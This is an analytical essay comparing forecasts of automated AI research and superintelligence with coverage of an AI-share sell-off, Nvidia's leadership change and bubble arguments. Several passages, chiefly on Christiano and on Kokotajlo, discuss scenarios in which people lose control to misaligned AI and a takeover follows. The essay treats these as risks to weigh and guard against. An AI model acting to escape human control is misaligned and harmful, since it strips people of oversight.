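| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has taken over research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
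| Run the group's full model, keeping only results that fit METR's figures | February 2027 |

Most of the methods start from METR's report or Anthropic's own data, so the similarity of their dates is less reassuring than it looks. If Anthropic's recent progress was unusually fast for some temporary reason, these forecasts would all be wrong in the same direction.

The earliest date, February 2027, is also the hardest to trust. The full model simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions about how AI research works. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The group then discarded the simulated futures that did not fit METR's figures and examined the rest. This method is reasonable if the model is sound, but a result with such a low predicted probability is also a reason to doubt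 the model. Lifland and colleagues spend part of the update looking for where theirs went wrong.

In the typical future that remained, AI also had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, which other evidence does not support. In the *TASTE* test that summer, Anthropic's Fable 5 was probably worse than experienced researchers at choosing between proposals. The test covered only safety research, but it makes the later dates in the table more believable than February.

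Mowshowitz asked people who had revised their timelines whether they were really "this sensitive" to the exact points on Anthropic's capability graph. The question applies well to a group that had become more confident in August and then moved its forecast so far in November. METR's report was important, but if one report can move a forecast this much, the forecast could move back if the next report is less striking.

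### Christiano's warning

Christiano gave the most alarming forecast, and his career makes it hard to dismiss. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduces him as head of the Alignment Research Center, former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and former leader of alignment work at OpenAI. At OpenAI, he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

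He told Patel there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. He used "superintelligence" to mean systems much better than people at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions.

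The figures that other people reported for Christiano differ because they rest on different conditions. Mowshowitz reports a 50% chance of a disastrous end if developers press ahead as fast as they can. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) adds that this figure covers three years and assumes that laboratories take no proactive steps. The 10% figure covers one year and allows for the possibility that somebody acts.

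Christiano starts from the same feedback loop as Patel and thinks that, at some point in it, people would quite likely lose control of the systems they were producing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano changed his view because systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month and METR had reported its doubling. Patel also relies on both developments, so Christiano's agreement with him adds little new evidence.

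Christiano wanted laboratories to pause only their work on improving the algorithms used for pre-training and reinforcement learning, until they could protect those algorithms. According to Constantin, Christiano claimed that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and reached Slack messages or shared code. He thought such access was enough to extract most of a company's work on algorithms.

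A laboratory that can't keep its methods secret can't slow down safely later. If it stops halfway through a research explosion because its models are behaving dangerously, a rival that has already stolen its methods can continue. Christiano estimated that better security would take months to put in place, possibly six to twelve. He thinks AI could become able to overthrow a government over about the same length of time, so a laboratory that waited for clearer warnings might start improving its security too late.

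This argument does not depend on his one-in-three estimate being right. If superintelligence is five years away, laboratories would still need secure methods before they built it. But the estimate does affect how large a sacrifice it would be to stop algorithmic work for a year. If the danger is distant, the sacrifice is large, because the laboratories could improve their security while research continued. Christiano admitted that few people shared his view, but thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

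Better security would not solve the problem of making a superintelligence do what people want. In Patel's summary, Christiano expected better grading of models' work to help for the next few generations of models, but gave no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will find a solution during the explosion, in which case its speed would matter as much as its date.

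Jurkovic and the AI Futures Project wanted a slowdown too. Jurkovic urged people without technical skills to press laboratories or California's government for one within 6 to 12 months. Lifland and his colleagues at the project preferred an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

### Dean Ball and the flying car

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argued early in 2026 that the automation of AI research was unlikely to come as one recognisable event, and that in an important sense it was already happening. His Hyperdimensional essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, treats automation as nearly certain and focuses on what kind of change it will bring. Mowshowitz's survey includes a later post in which Ball returned to the terminology of recursive self-improvement and how to approach it.

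Ball's essay describes two scenarios. In the first, AI improves much faster but remains the familiar kind of technology, and pundits complain that automated research has not lived up to its promises. Ball compares this to a sports car passing a bystander at 200 miles an hour, followed a few minutes later by another at 300. The difference is enormous to the driver, but the bystander may hardly notice. In the second scenario, the later car can fly. The technology itself changes, and the people nominally in charge can explain what the machine did but did not work it out themselves.

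Patel's forecast requires a different kind of progress in AI research, or at least much faster progress than Ball suggests. Ball imagines a laboratory with 1,000 research staff, 800 of whom look for gains within current methods and 200 for new methods. He uses Amodei's estimate that a laboratory's methods become about 4 times as efficient each year. If ten times as many researchers produced ten times the gain, the annual figure would be 40 times. Ball thinks this unlikely and suggests that automation might only raise the figure to 8 times, or to 4.8.

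These gains are smaller than they sound, because efficiency gains compound each year. At the ordinary rate of 4 times a year, efficiency grows 16 times in two years, 64 times in three and about 4,000 times in six. Ball's extreme case of 40 times in one year is therefore less than three ordinary years of progress, and his case of 8 times is a year and a half. Ball's numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out whatever the 200 people working on new methods might find. They suggest that a laboratory could become far more productive and still fall well short of Patel's compressed year.

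### Sceptics

Mowshowitz titled a section of his survey "There Are Many Skeptics", and several people had published their doubts before Patel's essay appeared. Naam argued in September that the feedback loop was much too weak to sustain itself. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan addressed an earlier step after Anthropic published its chart of how much research work Claude leads.

Narayanan listed six things that people tend to conflate: delegating a task to AI, automating the task, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. He argued that none of them amounts to the next, and cited software engineering as a precedent. A year earlier, many people had expected output to explode once AI could write nearly all code. Many teams had since reached that point, but they still needed people, shipped software only moderately faster, and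 had not clearly made it better for users. He expected the same when the share of research that Claude leads approaches 100%.

Narayanan gives two explanations. First, people can give AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, but someone still has to do the work between tasks that is hard to formalise. Second, science has what he calls a production-progress paradox, in which individual researchers produce more while science as a whole advances more slowly. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and arrives at similar ideas. His own research found that AI agents lacked creativity and judgement, but he leaves this out of his argument because newer models might overcome the problem.

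This is a good objection to one of the AI Futures Project's methods, which extends Anthropic's automation figures until AI has taken over the research. It is weaker against METR's doubling, because METR tried to measure how good the models had become, not how much the staff produced. Narayanan could reply that benchmark scores are not real progress either, since he thinks people can recognise scientific progress only in retrospect. But a model that does research tasks better is useful to a laboratory straight away, even if its contribution to science becomes clear only later.

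Narayanan also wants the human bottleneck to remain, because it gives people places to intervene. He regards a fully closed loop, with no people in it, as a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of compute. He and Christiano disagree about how fast AI research will accelerate, but both would restrict some activity inside laboratories before the dangerous system exists.

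The economist Noah Smith, who had published Naam's essay on his blog, came to doubt that people should be arguing about an explosion. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) complains that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near. He also mentions that the novelist Vernor Vinge expected the Singularity, in which AI rapidly makes itself smarter, between 2005 and 2030. Patel's new forecast falls just within that range.

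### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Patel invited Kokotajlo and Erdil to debate on 27 November, and they agreed on more than he had expected. He says they disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at above 50%.

Erdil attributed the gap to what he called a software-only singularity. In this scenario, the feedback loop runs on a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of data, apart from what AI generates, and continues through "many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out". It might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought this was possible but that the existing evidence did not justify much confidence in it, and he gave it perhaps a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

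That spoken estimate is a little lower than the figure in Patel's summary, because it covers the three years after the debate, which end in late 2029 rather than at the end of 2028. Erdil can accept that AI is speeding up research today and still expect the gains to run out before they amount to an explosion. METR's doubling is evidence for the start of the loop, but it provides much less evidence about how long the loop would last.

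Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He thought progress would then probably accelerate a lot. Remaining weaknesses, such as AI's need for a lot of data to learn something, would "melt away relatively quickly", leaving systems that learn flexibly from all kinds of experience.

His conclusion requires each step to be quite likely. If full automation before 2029 has an 80% chance, and a large enough acceleration then has a 70% chance of happening in time, the combined chance is 56%. If the second figure is 25% instead, the combined chance is 20%, which is Erdil's estimate. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the two men could agree about automated research and still disagree as much as they did about superintelligence.

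Kokotajlo and Erdil both thought the gap between them was not huge, and their probabilities support that view. Kokotajlo gave an explosion before 2029 at least two and a half times the probability that Erdil did, and Erdil gave no explosion by then at least 1.6 times the probability that Kokotajlo did. With ratios this small, neither outcome would do much to settle who had reasoned better.

They agreed that even the lower figure warranted a serious plan, which the world did not have. They also thought the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be necessary to make superintelligence go well. Erdil thought it was too early to pause, but Kokotajlo's group had called for a pause two weeks earlier.

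They also disagreed about how AIs that greatly outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he expected people to lose control to misaligned AIs in a couple of years unless companies slowed down substantially, but not necessarily to be dead by then. This disagreement affects the case for a pause more than it affects the dates, because someone who expects future AIs to be kind has less reason to delay them, however soon they arrive.

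Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, which can be reconciled with his 20% chance of an explosion by the end of 2028. If an explosion would soon bring full automation, his figures would imply that the chance of full automation is about 10% a year until the end of 2028 and about 4% a year from then until 2040. That drop would make sense if he thinks current methods will either lead to an explosion soon or settle into slower progress. If automating physical work would take many years even after an explosion, the calculation does not apply, because the two figures measure quite different things.

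### Which forecasts can be compared

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Stated in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 | August |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown | 10 November |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | 10 November |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | A couple of years, possibly months | 13 November |
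| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | 13 November |
| Jurkovic | Superintelligence | Median perhaps early 2028, without a slowdown | 13 November |
| Christiano | AI much better than people at almost everything | About 1/3 within a year, without a slowdown | 16 November |
| Christiano | AI takeover | About 10% within a year | 16 November |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 | 18 November |
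| Kokotajlo | Fully automated AI research | Slightly over 50% in 2027 | 27 November |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert, after an explosion | Over 50% before 2029 | 27 November |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert, after an explosion | About 20% before 2029 | 27 November |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | 27 November |

Mowshowitz's forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher can be compared directly with the AI Futures Project's, since he uses the group's term and names the group when he disagrees with it. Patel's version is slightly different. The group's milestone could arrive before AI matched the best researchers in every respect, because a company might prefer a million fast AI researchers to the best human team even if no single AI had the judgement of the team's best member. This would account for some of the difference in dates.

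The forecasts of superintelligence are close enough for a rough comparison. Christiano's one-in-three chance by November 2027 is just below the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range for the end of that year, but he set a higher bar, since he meant AI much better than people rather than only as good as the best of them. Jurkovic's median of early 2028 implies a slightly less than 50% chance by the end of 2027. Erdil and Kokotajlo answered the same question about the same period, so their two rows in the table are the most directly comparable.

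The takeover forecast should be treated separately from the others because it depends on people losing control of AI as well as on AI becoming powerful enough. Erdil's date for full automation should also be treated separately, because full automation may require robots and factories that superintelligence, as Patel uses the term, does not.

Several of the earliest dates also apply only if nobody slows down AI development. If there were a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent superintelligence that year, Christiano's one-in-three chance would fall to about 23% overall. Patel did not make his forecast conditional on this. If 2030 is his median, he expects superintelligence about two years later than Jurkovic does. If he is instead nearly sure that it will arrive before 2030, his median could be as early as these researchers' dates.

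## How the press set the prediction beside talk of an AI bubble

Patel published his prediction when AI shares were falling and Jensen Huang, the industry's best-known executive, had just resigned from Nvidia. Researchers compared Patel's dates with their own, but journalists also had these events to consider. In a report on NewsBreak, a news aggregator, Brian Buntz of the trade publication R&D World set Patel's claim against Huang's departure and growing talk of a bubble.

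The press naturally paired the two stories because Patel's essay came out one day after Huang's resignation. But Huang did not leave because of anything that had happened in AI research, and his departure is very weak evidence of how soon AI will match human researchers. A reader who sees both stories in one article may still read too much into the timing, and take Patel's forecast as the sort of thing people believe near the top of a boom, or the bubble talk as a complaint from people who haven't followed the research.

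### "Driving" AI research

Buntz's report changes the prediction by describing AI as "driving" AI research, whereas Patel wrote of AIs as good at that research as the best humans.

A reader told that AI will soon drive AI research could answer that it already does or that it is nowhere near doing so, depending on what "drive" means. AI was arguably driving research at Anthropic before Patel published anything. Near the start of his essay, he quotes METR's finding that a "majority of this acceleration today is likely attributable" to Anthropic's use of AI. But if driving research means deciding where it goes, AI was not doing that, since people still gave the instructions even for the quarter of the work that Claude led.

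Patel's own test compares AI's abilities with those of leading researchers. AI could pass it without driving a laboratory's progress, if the laboratory had a model as good as its best people but kept those people in charge. AI could also drive most of the progress and still fail the test, if a very large number of mediocre agents did the work and none had the judgement of a leading researcher.

A short news item has room for Patel's date but little of his reasoning. The essay's title is about mathematics, but he put the date in the subtitle, "Why I now expect superintelligence by 2030". His reading of the whole essay aloud lasts about 44 minutes.

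Patel also gave readers grounds for suspicion when he wrote that AIs were producing hundreds of important mathematical results as side quests to "hype up future model releases". The results are real whatever the motive for announcing them, but if companies use them to promote their next model, a journalist has a fair reason to mention share prices in the same article.

### Who examined the argument

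Most of the published criticism that addressed Patel's reasoning step by step came from readers and essayists. When Patel answered his critics on 24 November, he said that lots of people had objected and that many of their points were "quite interesting and compelling". He began with a comment from a reader named Jim.

Newsletters covered the wider debate at greater length than a news report could. On 20 November Mowshowitz went through Patel's interview with Paul Christiano in order, paraphrasing each point and replying beneath it, so readers can see which claim he is disputing. He was writing about the interview rather than Patel's essay, and Christiano's warning was more obviously newsworthy.

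Headlines can easily drop a forecast's conditions. EconoTimes, for example, left Christiano's assumption of no precautions out of its headline about a 50% risk of takeover. A headline such as "Superintelligence by 2030" would likewise leave out the two earlier predictions in Patel's forecast that must come true first.

### The fall in AI shares

The sell-off had begun before Huang resigned. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy share index, fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. METR published its assessment of Anthropic the same day.

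In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, Reuters attributed the fall to investors' worries about how companies would finance their AI spending, what returns it would bring, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. An investor could have all these worries and still accept that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before.

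Chip shares fell much further than the index. Thompson (2026) wrote in *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?* that by 17 November Nvidia had lost nearly 40% of its market value since October, and that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index had fallen by the same amount. 24/7 Wall St. later put the semiconductor index's loss over October and November at a quarter. Both figures can be right if Thompson measured from a peak during October, or if chip shares recovered somewhat after he wrote.

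The market as a whole did not keep falling at that pace. Xinhua reported the Nasdaq at 24,187 after another bad day on 4 December, only about half a percent below its level on 5 November. Huang's resignation had not caused a lasting collapse in technology shares by then. Its effect on Nvidia is harder to judge, because The New York Times had reported on Huang as early as 29 October, so the scandal and the general sell-off overlapped.

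### Huang's resignation

Nvidia's board announced the resignation on 12 November, before the market opened. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Huang also left the board, and the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive while remaining CFO. Nvidia began looking inside and outside the company for a permanent successor. Franzen (2026), in VentureBeat's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigns*, linked the resignation to New York Times reports that Huang had had affairs with a subordinate and with a businesswoman whom US intelligence believed to be a Chinese spy.

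Some of the coverage was more about the company than the technology. In Marketplace's *Jensen Huang is out. What does that mean for Nvidia* (2026), Erik Gordon of the University of Michigan said Huang had become "too much danger for the company". A second Marketplace piece, *Is Nvidia "too big to fail"?* (2026), took its title from the banking term for a firm whose collapse would do so much damage that a government would have to rescue it. It also repeated a Business Insider figure of about 60 people reporting directly to Huang. Someone now had to coordinate them, and the interim chief executive already had a full-time job.

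Parekh wrote that Nvidia had lost the man who was its chief salesman, dealmaker and diplomat. His role as dealmaker mattered most to anyone worried about a bubble, because Nvidia was helping to pay for the boom as well as supplying it.

### How Nvidia helped to pay for its own sales

Critics call the arrangement circular financing. In a hypothetical case, Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory. The laboratory uses the money to rent computing power from a data-centre company, which spends it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has made $10 billion of sales and owns part of the laboratory, but no outside customer has yet paid for anything. If the laboratory finds enough paying users, the deal has only brought the chips into use sooner, but if it doesn't, Nvidia loses both its investment and a customer.

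Franzen reports that the International Monetary Fund examined 14 AI financing deals made since 2023. It counted about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, connected with $1.4 trillion in future revenue commitments. These sums overlap. But the debt is more than twice the equity, and borrowers must make payments whether or not the promised revenue arrives.

Some lenders had become nervous before Huang's resignation. Reuters reported on 1 October that they wanted stronger guarantees for deals that Nvidia backed, because they were unsure how long its processors would earn enough to cover the loans. Nvidia replied that its outside financing partners independently judged the customers' commitments, the expected cash flow and the equipment's resale value. Franzen points out that rapid improvement makes each new chip attractive but can also reduce the value of older chips bought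 with borrowed money.

He asked whether Huang's exit would pop the bubble, and answered that the evidence did not show it would be enough on its own. In its latest quarter, Nvidia had made $63.7 billion in operating income on revenue of $96.2 billion, $89 billion of it from data centres. Chips it had already delivered would keep working whoever ran the company. These are good reasons to expect no sudden collapse, but they are weaker evidence about the next few years, because a supplier that finances its customers can report excellent earnings until those customers run short of money.

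Early trading also supported Franzen. Nvidia and some companies that depend on it came under pressure, while its rivals AMD and Broadcom gained. Investors who expected demand for AI chips to disappear would have had little reason to buy either rival. The market was partly worried about whether Huang's successor would be as willing to finance other companies' expansion. But the article appeared only about half an hour after the New York market opened, so it covered very little trading. Franzen expected lenders to examine new deals more closely, which could slow the building of data centres without large-scale cancellations of existing projects.

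Torres (2026) was gloomier in *The Jensen Huang Debacle and the AI Bubble*, a newsletter post from two days before the resignation. Torres quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus's opinion that Nvidia's fall "could tank the whole AI investment market" and predicted that a burst bubble would probably cause a significant recession. Torres called part of what Marcus had written hyperbolic but agreed that Nvidia's fall would be immensely bad for the industry. Franzen's doubt that losing Huang would be enough to bring Nvidia down is compatible with Torres's account of what would happen if it fell.

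### Marcus and Chanos make the case for a bubble

NPR interviewed Marcus the morning after the resignation about what was at stake for Nvidia and the mess its new chief executive had inherited (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026). A station in Oregon presented the interview as a story about the industry, under a headline that begins *Jensen Huang is out. An AI expert explains what his exit means* and goes on to mention "the AI boom". A station in Florida presented the same interview as a story about the company, under the headline *Nvidia's interim CEO inherits risky AI bets and a legal mess* (2026).

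NPR introduced Marcus as an AI expert, but he is also one of the best-known people arguing that AI companies are overvalued. Marcus had argued this at length in a podcast with the short seller Jim Chanos before Huang resigned. 龙 describes their discussion in *“AI空头”思考*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

Chanos's argument is about the large cloud companies, which build most of their data centres in the hope of renting them out. He looks at the return on each new round of investment:

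return on new investment = rise in yearly profit / extra money invested

Suppose a company invests $100 billion and its yearly profit rises by $20 billion, a return of 20%. If the next $200 billion adds another $24 billion, the return on that money is 12%. If the $300 billion after that also adds $24 billion, the return is 8%. Profit rises each time, but if capital costs the company 10% a year, the last investment makes its shareholders poorer.

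Chanos said the real returns had peaked in 2024 and fallen quickly since. If the decline continued, even the best-placed cloud company would earn less than its cost of capital by the middle of 2027, and he thought the market was not at all prepared for that. He regards an AI data centre as an equipment-rental business, which has to keep replacing what it rents out. He said older data centres had earned only low to middling single-digit returns before tax, even while the cloud business was growing fast.

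This is the most testable claim in the bubble coverage, because it has a date and companies publish the accounts needed to check it. One weakness is that a company pays for a data centre before the data centre earns anything, so returns measured this way fall during any rapid build-out, including one that later pays off. Extending the recent decline to 2027 assumes that revenue won't catch up. Chanos also has a financial interest in the claim, since a short seller makes money when the shares he bets against fall.

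Marcus based his argument on the technology. In August 2023 he had written that every AI company was doing the same thing, so none had a lasting technical advantage and a price war was inevitable. He now said that no company could keep a lead for more than two weeks, and that the price of a token had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in two or three years. That fall is good for customers, but whether it ruins the sellers depends on how far their costs fell too, which can't be worked out from the price alone.

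Marcus also said that making models larger had stopped yielding much improvement by about 2024. In his view, recent gains came from the software around a model, such as tools that let it run code, which he traces to an older tradition of AI based on explicit symbols and rules. Patel could accept a good deal of this, because his forecast depends on AI finding better methods rather than on ever-larger models. He would probably credit changes in training more than Marcus does.

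Marcus compared OpenAI to WeWork, the office-rental company that lost most of its value after its plan to sell shares to the public failed. He said that OpenAI expected to spend about $300 billion over the next three or four years, and that its valuation depended on a promise to build AGI, which it did not know how to do. He suspected that OpenAI was delaying its own share sale to avoid publishing its accounts.

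If Marcus is right that confident dates for AGI help hold up AI valuations, it makes sense for a journalist to ask what a new forecast like Patel's is worth to investors. Treating Patel's essay as a sales pitch would be unfair, since he runs no laboratory and had spent much of the previous year and a half explaining what AI could not do. But a forecast from a known doubter may persuade investors more than the same forecast from OpenAI.

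Other writers took the bubble for granted. In *The NVIDIA Bubble*, Zitron (2026) describes his paid newsletter as a weekly study of the AI bubble's finances, with earlier instalments on AI debt and Oracle. His subscribers already believe in the bubble and read him for the details. Thompson answered "No!" to his own headline in a newsletter post published the same day.

Some business news about AI was good that month. Buntz (2026), in *Twist CEO sees potential for triple-digit AI order growth*, reported on 24 November that Twist Bioscience's revenue from AI drug discovery rose 175% in its 2026 financial year. Its chief executive, Emily Leproust, saw potential for orders to at least double again the next year. This is evidence that demand had spread well beyond chips, but it doesn't show that the demand will last, because Twist, like Nvidia, is a supplier, and its customers may be spending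 on discoveries that haven't yet earned them money.

### Huang on bubbles and self-improvement

Huang's name was shorthand for the market in the coverage of his resignation, but he had also taken a public position on recursive self-improvement. 龙 reports in *黄仁勋发声* that Huang described it at the 2026 All-In Summit as a set of sensible engineering ideas. In his account, a model can learn from examples, collect skills, reflect on its mistakes and practise on synthetic data. A company can add these lessons through a small set of extra weights and retrain the whole model later. Huang thought some people had weaponised the term to suggest a process spiralling out of control.

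He answered them by pointing out that a company must evaluate and test a product before releasing it. But the loop Patel describes runs inside a laboratory, where a company can use a model for research for months before any customer sees it.

Huang also used some of Patel's terms to make much smaller claims. He agreed with a suggestion that AGI had arrived, and said superintelligence already existed in narrow fields. His example was a self-driving car with a tenth of the human accident rate, which he said didn't need to be able to do anything else. A machine that does one thing well does not meet Patel's definition. Quoting the two men together without their definitions would make their views sound much closer than they were.

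On 19 November 2025, a year before his resignation, Huang also rejected the idea of a bubble, while acknowledging "a lot of talk about an AI bubble". Gerut (2025) reported his remarks for Fortune in *Jensen Huang pours cold water on an AI bubble*. Talk of a bubble was therefore well established long before the scandal, and before Patel changed his mind.

### When the podcast fed doubts about AI

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel on his podcast that AGI was still about a decade away. Coverage of the interview fed doubts about AI while investors were arguing over a bubble. The interview was useful to people who thought the boom had gone too far, and journalists could easily connect it to the bubble debate, because if AGI was that far off, companies might be spending too much on it too soon.

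Karpathy had not said that AI shares were overpriced, and his forecast was no gloomier than Patel's own at the time.

By November 2026, Patel's forecast no longer supported doubts about the AI boom. He now expected superintelligence within about four years, while investors had become less willing to pay for the companies that might build it.

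## Whether a bubble and a research explosion can both be real

The fall in AI shares counts against Patel's prediction only to the extent that it would have been less likely if he were right. People with a lot of money at stake may have sold because they don't believe that superintelligence is less than four years away, but they also had other reasons to sell, such as the midterm elections and Huang's scandal.

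Suppose a reader gave Patel's forecast a 30% chance before the fall, and thinks a fall this large had a 40% chance if he is right and a 50% chance if he is wrong. The reader should now give the forecast about a 26% chance. For that estimate to drop to 10%, the fall would have to be almost four times as likely if Patel is wrong as if he is right.

The inference from share prices also conflates what AI can do with who earns money from it and whether future earnings will justify today's prices and debts. AI could become excellent at research while competition passes most of the gains to customers. A company could make large profits and still disappoint shareholders who paid too much. Investors distinguished between companies on 25 November, when shares in AI infrastructure fell again while Anthropic's rose, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic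 closes higher*.

Share prices and research have already moved in opposite directions once. In a March interview with Thompson (2026), *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*, the investor Paul Kedrosky said that two years earlier, a big technology company gained about two dollars of market value for each dollar of AI spending it announced. By October or November 2025, he said, such announcements were reducing a company's value. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic compares progress before and after October 2025, so investors turned against AI spending at about the time that research at one leading laboratory sped up.

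### Four combinations

A research explosion and a bubble could both be real. Even if superintelligence earned enough to justify almost any price, today's shareholders and lenders would benefit only if the earnings went to them and arrived before the debts fell due. Chanos expects even the best-placed cloud company to earn less than its cost of capital by mid-2027, while Patel's dates allow superintelligence to arrive as late as 2030. A company that defaulted in 2027 would gain nothing from superintelligence that arrived in 2029, although whoever bought its data centres cheaply might gain a lot.

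| Combination | Revenue | Share prices | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and explosion | Grows fast, but too late for some borrowers or mostly at other companies | Many AI shares stay down, while a few rise enormously | Accelerates well beyond METR's doubling |
| Bubble, no explosion | Falls short of what companies have promised to spend | Stay down across the industry | Stays near twice the old pace or slips back |
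| Explosion, no bubble | Overtakes the spending commitments | Recover and pass their October records | Accelerates well beyond METR's doubling |
| Neither | Grows enough to pay for the data centres | Give ordinary returns | Roughly steady |

The last combination gets the least attention, though it is close to what Lambert expects of the technology. In that case, AI would be a large, profitable industry that kept improving at a good pace, and both Patel and Marcus would be wrong.

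Research speed is the only column that shows whether there is an explosion, and it is the hardest for outsiders to observe. Share prices are public, whereas METR's estimate of research speed depended on one company's private records. Prices in November 2026 fitted all four rows, because shares can fall sharply in any of them before they recover.

### Thompson's case that the bubble had not burst

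In his post of 17 November, Thompson argued that the AI boom looked nothing like the dot-com bubble. He quoted the economist Jason Furman's figures showing that, since the end of 2019, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had risen about 135% and the companies' earnings about 125%. Investors were therefore paying only about 4% more for each dollar of earnings. Nvidia traded at less than 13 times its earnings, while some dot-com favourites had traded at several hundred times theirs.

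The dot-com bubble burst because supply had exceeded demand. By the early 2000s, telecommunications companies had laid so much fibre-optic cable that more than 95% of it was unused. In AI, demand exceeded supply, as shown by a rise of more than 50% in the price of renting an Nvidia H100 chip since the previous December.

The rental price is the best of this evidence, because a glut of chips would push it down. It doesn't prove that the final customers want so much AI, since some of the chips go to laboratories that are spending investors' money. Nvidia's low share price relative to earnings is less reassuring. The company's profits come from the spending that critics call excessive, and if they halved, the same share price would be nearly 26 times earnings. Investors may be paying so little for each dollar of earnings because they expect profits to fall like that.

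Thompson also thought the case for a bubble was easy to make. He listed Huang's resignation, higher borrowing costs, signs of slower revenue growth at the leading laboratories, and an election that may have strengthened politicians hostile to AI. He thought these pressures made one another worse. For instance, a laboratory whose revenue is growing more slowly has to borrow more just as borrowing becomes more expensive. Of the four, only slower revenue growth could be a sign that AI is less capable than people had hoped.

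He also asked whether AGI could hurt Nvidia, "the company that made AGI possible". It plausibly could. If a research explosion made software a thousand times as efficient, customers could do the same work with a thousandth of the chips, and their use of AI would have to grow a thousandfold to keep Nvidia's sales level. It might, because cheaper AI would find new uses and laboratories would still want chips for experiments. But AI as good as the best engineers could also help other companies design competing chips, or rewrite the software that makes it hard for customers to leave Nvidia.

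Some of Nvidia's customers were already thinking of leaving. Parekh cites an executive at a neocloud, a company that specialises in renting out AI chips, who was considering chips from Google and AMD now that Huang had gone. An investor who believed Patel's prediction could therefore have good reason to sell Nvidia shares.

### Railways and fibre

Kedrosky has no doubt that AI is a bubble, and ranks it among perhaps the five largest in the history of infrastructure. He also calls AI an incredibly important technology, and insists that the two claims are separate. Thompson told him that the biggest investors were spending about $700 billion a year on AI, or roughly one Apollo programme every five months.

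Kedrosky's main comparison is with American railways. Railway companies eventually abandoned about half the track they had laid in the peak periods of the mid-nineteenth century. A series of crashes, starting in 1873, destroyed many of the companies and their lenders. Yet by 1900 railways had opened up the West and made up about 60% of the value of the American stock market, so it would have been unreasonable to call them a failed technology because of the 1873 crash.

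The railway comparison shows that a bubble can form around a technology that changes a country, but not that a bubble and a research explosion can happen together, because railways did not do the research that improved them, as Patel predicts AI will. Railways also took 27 years to go from the crash of 1873 to dominance in 1900, while Patel allows about four years for everything he predicts.

Railway track and fibre lasted long enough for later owners to find a use for them. AI chips lose their value much sooner, since each new generation does far more work for the same electricity. But a laboratory that still had cash after a crash might get a few years of cheap compute from bankrupt rivals or the owners of their data centres, which could speed up its research.

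### Weak returns as a sign of weak AI

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change*, asks whether a crash should change people's minds about AGI arriving soon. Its author suspects a bubble because investors expect AI to raise productivity significantly, and the evidence seems to show it hasn't yet. The author expects this to continue because language models have fundamental weaknesses and each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller practical benefit. If that is right, a crash would result from AI's limits and would be fair evidence against Patel's prediction.

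The argument is stronger than an appeal to share prices. A laboratory can tune a model to do well on a benchmark, but a customer who pays monthly will stop paying if the work isn't useful. AI research also resembles the jobs at which AI disappoints customers, because its goals are often unclear. Epoch AI looked for a model that met its standard for an employee and found none, which fits this view well.

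Patel accepts much of the premise, but his answer to Jim, that AI can be a poor general employee and still be very good at research with checkable results, applies here too. Research use can also develop sooner than commercial use because a laboratory can use a new model as soon as it is trained and has engineers on hand who know its faults. A bank has to wait for the release, check the model and reorganise its work around it.

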